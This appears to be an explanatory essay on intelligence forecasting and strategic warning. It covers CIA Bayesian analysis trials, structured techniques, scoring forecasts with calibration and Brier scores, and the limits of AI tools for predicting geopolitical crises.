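According to *Theorem for Prediction*, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed a mathematical simulation in the summer of 1967 of how analysts make predictions in a crisis, so that a machine could combine the evidence. Zlotnick explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that analysts gave their odds on a hypothesis only at the start. After that, they judged only how strongly each new item counted for or against it, and a computer updated the odds by Bayes' rule. Some psychologists had found that people judge single items better than they combine many. If so, the method would be most useful when many weak reports arrive over a long period.

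Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial on a real problem as it unfolded. At the end of August 1969, six senior CIA analysts estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China in September. Their answers ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Each week they gave a new direct estimate, listed the events that had influenced them, and judged how likely each event would have been if an attack were coming and if it were not.

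No attack came, so the lower estimates were closer to the truth. The calculated probability had always been lower than the direct estimate for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85 percent. This is very weak evidence that the method works, since a rule that halved every direct estimate would have been more accurate than all six analysts.

The trial was more useful as a record of how each analyst weighed the evidence. Before it, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The record showed, for instance, that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as strong evidence against war.

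From 1974 to 1976 the agency's Office of Political Research issued regular Bayesian reports on possible wars in Vietnam, on the Chinese border and in the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives the example of an analyst who puts the probability that Israel is planning an attack at 10 percent. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is on a war footing. The analyst thinks this statement is 99 percent likely if an attack is coming and 80 percent likely if not, so the probability rises to 12 percent. Ten independent items of that strength would raise it from 10 percent to about 48 percent, though most people would dismiss any one of them.

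Schweitzer reports that the calculated probabilities moved away from 50 percent earlier than the analysts' own judgment did, as Edwards's experiments on conservatism would predict. But none of the wars considered in the series on the Middle East and the Chinese border happened, so those series could not show whether the method would have detected a war in advance. A few analysts also adjusted their answers to get the result they wanted. The office largely stopped this by leaving names off the main charts.

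The office's practice of dropping old evidence would have been a serious weakness against slow change. Because the question was always whether war would come within the next 30 days, the office kept recalculating from a fixed span of recent items. It also updated the analysts' starting probabilities from time to time. Each calculation would have included only a small part of a build-up spread over five years. Zlotnick pointed out that old evidence does lose value when governments change their minds, but a shipyard remains evidence for much longer than a speech. An office that wanted to detect slow change would have to keep some kinds of evidence longer than others.

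Zlotnick also warned that a mathematical rule cannot correct an analyst's misreading of a single piece of evidence. In 1962, for example, an analyst who thought it foolish for Moscow to put missiles in Cuba would have doubted the refugees who reported seeing them.

### Structured techniques and training

Intelligence services also teach structured techniques, which are set procedures such as listing rival explanations and checking each item of evidence against all of them. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that services adopted their standard methods on the authority of respected insiders, without systematically testing whether they worked. Drawing on research on judgment, they hypothesize that some current practices may make reports worse. This possibility justifies testing the techniques but not yet abandoning them.

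Where researchers have tested these methods, the results are modest. In one technique, experts list past cases that resemble the present one and rate how similar each is. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that this raised the share of correct predictions about decisions in eight conflicts from 32 to 46 percent. The sample was small, and more than half of the predictions were still wrong.

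In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel gave 43 analysts probability problems, taught them briefly how to organise the information, and then gave them comparable problems. After the lesson, their answers were more consistent with Bayes' rule. Because they were retested immediately, the experiment does not show whether the gain lasted or carried over to their work. In an earlier study by Donnell and DuCharme, a similar gain did not carry over to a different task.

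### Scoring forecasts

A service can learn whether any of these methods helps only if it measures the accuracy of its estimates. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014) found that American intelligence agencies had never done this systematically, although they graded how well analysts had followed procedure. Mandel and Irwin (2021) wrote in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still did not track accuracy.

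The Canadian service that Mandel and Barnes studied was an exception. Its forecasts were very well calibrated, so events rated 10 percent likely happened about 10 percent of the time. They also discriminated very well, assigning higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study in *Judging political judgment* but worried about comparing it with earlier research in which experts had done badly. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts discriminated better on easier questions, so a service that answers easy questions will look better than one that answers hard ones.

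Many intelligence forecasts are of a kind that is usually safe. One example that the Canadian study's lead researcher gave in Policy Options was that two countries were very unlikely to decide on an offensive war in the next six months, which counted as a probability of 10 percent. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. An analyst who gives 10 percent for war in each of 20 half-years, and is right until war breaks out in the last one, gets an average of

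(19 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 20 = 0.05

On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. An analyst who kept giving war a low probability would still have an excellent score after missing a ten-year build-up and the war that followed. To measure whether analysts notice slow change, a service would have to score forecasts of quantities, such as the number of missiles in five years. The results take years to arrive, though Nordhaus's test of successive forecast revisions can show a problem sooner.

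CIA analyst Bobby W. argues in *The Limits of Prediction* (2019) that analysts are good at projecting current trends and poor at predicting breaks with them. In 1983, a review panel blamed the agencies' worst errors on a "prejudice toward continuity". Analysts should therefore be good at predicting steady growth, provided they measure it over enough years to see the trend.

### Small, frequent revisions

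*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran between 2011 and 2015, in which five university groups competed on hundreds of questions. *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, found that the most accurate forecasters revised their answers often and in small steps. This alone does not show that small revisions improve accuracy, because diligent people may both revise this way and be more accurate for other reasons. Scientific American describes an experiment in which the researchers gave an hour of training to about half the forecasters, chosen at random. The trained group then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and was more accurate than the control group. The training could have improved accuracy in other ways too, but it clearly did not make people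 too timid in revising their forecasts.

The finding is compatible with the advice to revise further when evidence warrants it, because the right size for a revision depends on whether the evidence arrives gradually or all at once. An analyst should make 20 small revisions if 20 reports each justify adding 10 missiles to an estimate, but should add all 200 at once if a single photograph justifies it.

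### Getting a decision maker to act

The methods described so far mainly help an analyst see a change. If only analysts see that a cumulative sum has passed its threshold, decision makers have not been warned. Grabo held that a warning is useless unless it reaches decision makers and convinces them. They must also know that it was a warning and trust the people who gave it.

Numbers can help convey a warning. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts how American military staff gave the 1961 plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30 percent chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable. A number would have prevented that misunderstanding, though it can also look more exact than it is, as Schweitzer warned.

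Yes-or-no thresholds give a decision maker an occasion to act. The climate-display experiment suggests that people take a trend more seriously when they see it as a threshold crossed. A government could agree in advance, for example, to review its defences when a rival's force passes 125 missiles and to begin new spending at 150. The invented force that starts at 100 and grows by 8 percent a year would pass those marks in years 3 and 6. But if the counts run 10 percent too high, the reported force will pass the first mark in year 2, and if they run 10 percent too low, in year 5. The threshold makes the date look more certain than the evidence justifies, and officials may relax when the count is just below it.

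Bobby W. recommends that analysts and policymakers regularly review the indicators together, so that they interpret events the same way. This would make it harder for a minister to dismiss a change after agreeing that it would matter, but it takes up senior people's time in years when little happens. It could also draw analysts into defending a policy. Policymakers would have more reason to trust a service that scored its forecasts and published or shared the results.

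### AI tools and pooled signals

AI could take over much of the record-keeping. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study for an American policy group and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, draws on recent research and interviews with officials and technical experts. The researchers found that in April 2025 no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They saw the most promise in tracking indicators of conflict across more data than people can read and working out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in regions intelligence services usually neglect.

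Two reported successes are a company's prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an American military system's prediction of Taliban attacks. These are hard to interpret without a count of false alarms. An AI system running a cumulative sum on 500 weekly indicators, with the settings used above, would produce about 35 false alarms a year. By a formula that Bourazas gives, cutting this to one a year would mean raising the threshold from 8 to about 15, and detecting the half-unit rise would then take about 57 weeks instead of 29.

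AI systems have become much more capable since April 2025, but this only partly removes the two obstacles that Balakrishnan and colleagues identified: crises are rare and inconsistently recorded, and leaders sometimes act on impulse. Testing a model on old crises is also difficult, because if it was trained on later accounts of a crisis, its training data already includes the hindsight that Zlotnick's group tried to exclude from its replays. A fair test would have to use current events, and most of those end without a war, as when the Soviet Union did not attack China.

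Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that the United States and Britain first agree on common standards for data, then build models to assist analysts, and finally combine the models in one simulation. They expect the project to be expensive and politically sensitive. The first stage would be useful even if the simulation never worked, because an office needs consistent records to maintain a fixed baseline.

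The Center for a New American Security recommended in 2026 that Washington track both the inputs to AI and its performance. This would also require somebody to pool scattered evidence about chips, power supplies, staff and models. The Watch Committee is a precedent for a permanent body that does this. Schweitzer's reports give some evidence that pooling helps, since analysts from different offices submitted surprisingly few of the same items. A pooled list would let analysts see more of the change, but the body would also need regular access to the officials who decide on export controls and defence spending. The Watch Committee had such access because it reported directly to policy officials as well as to the heads of intelligence.
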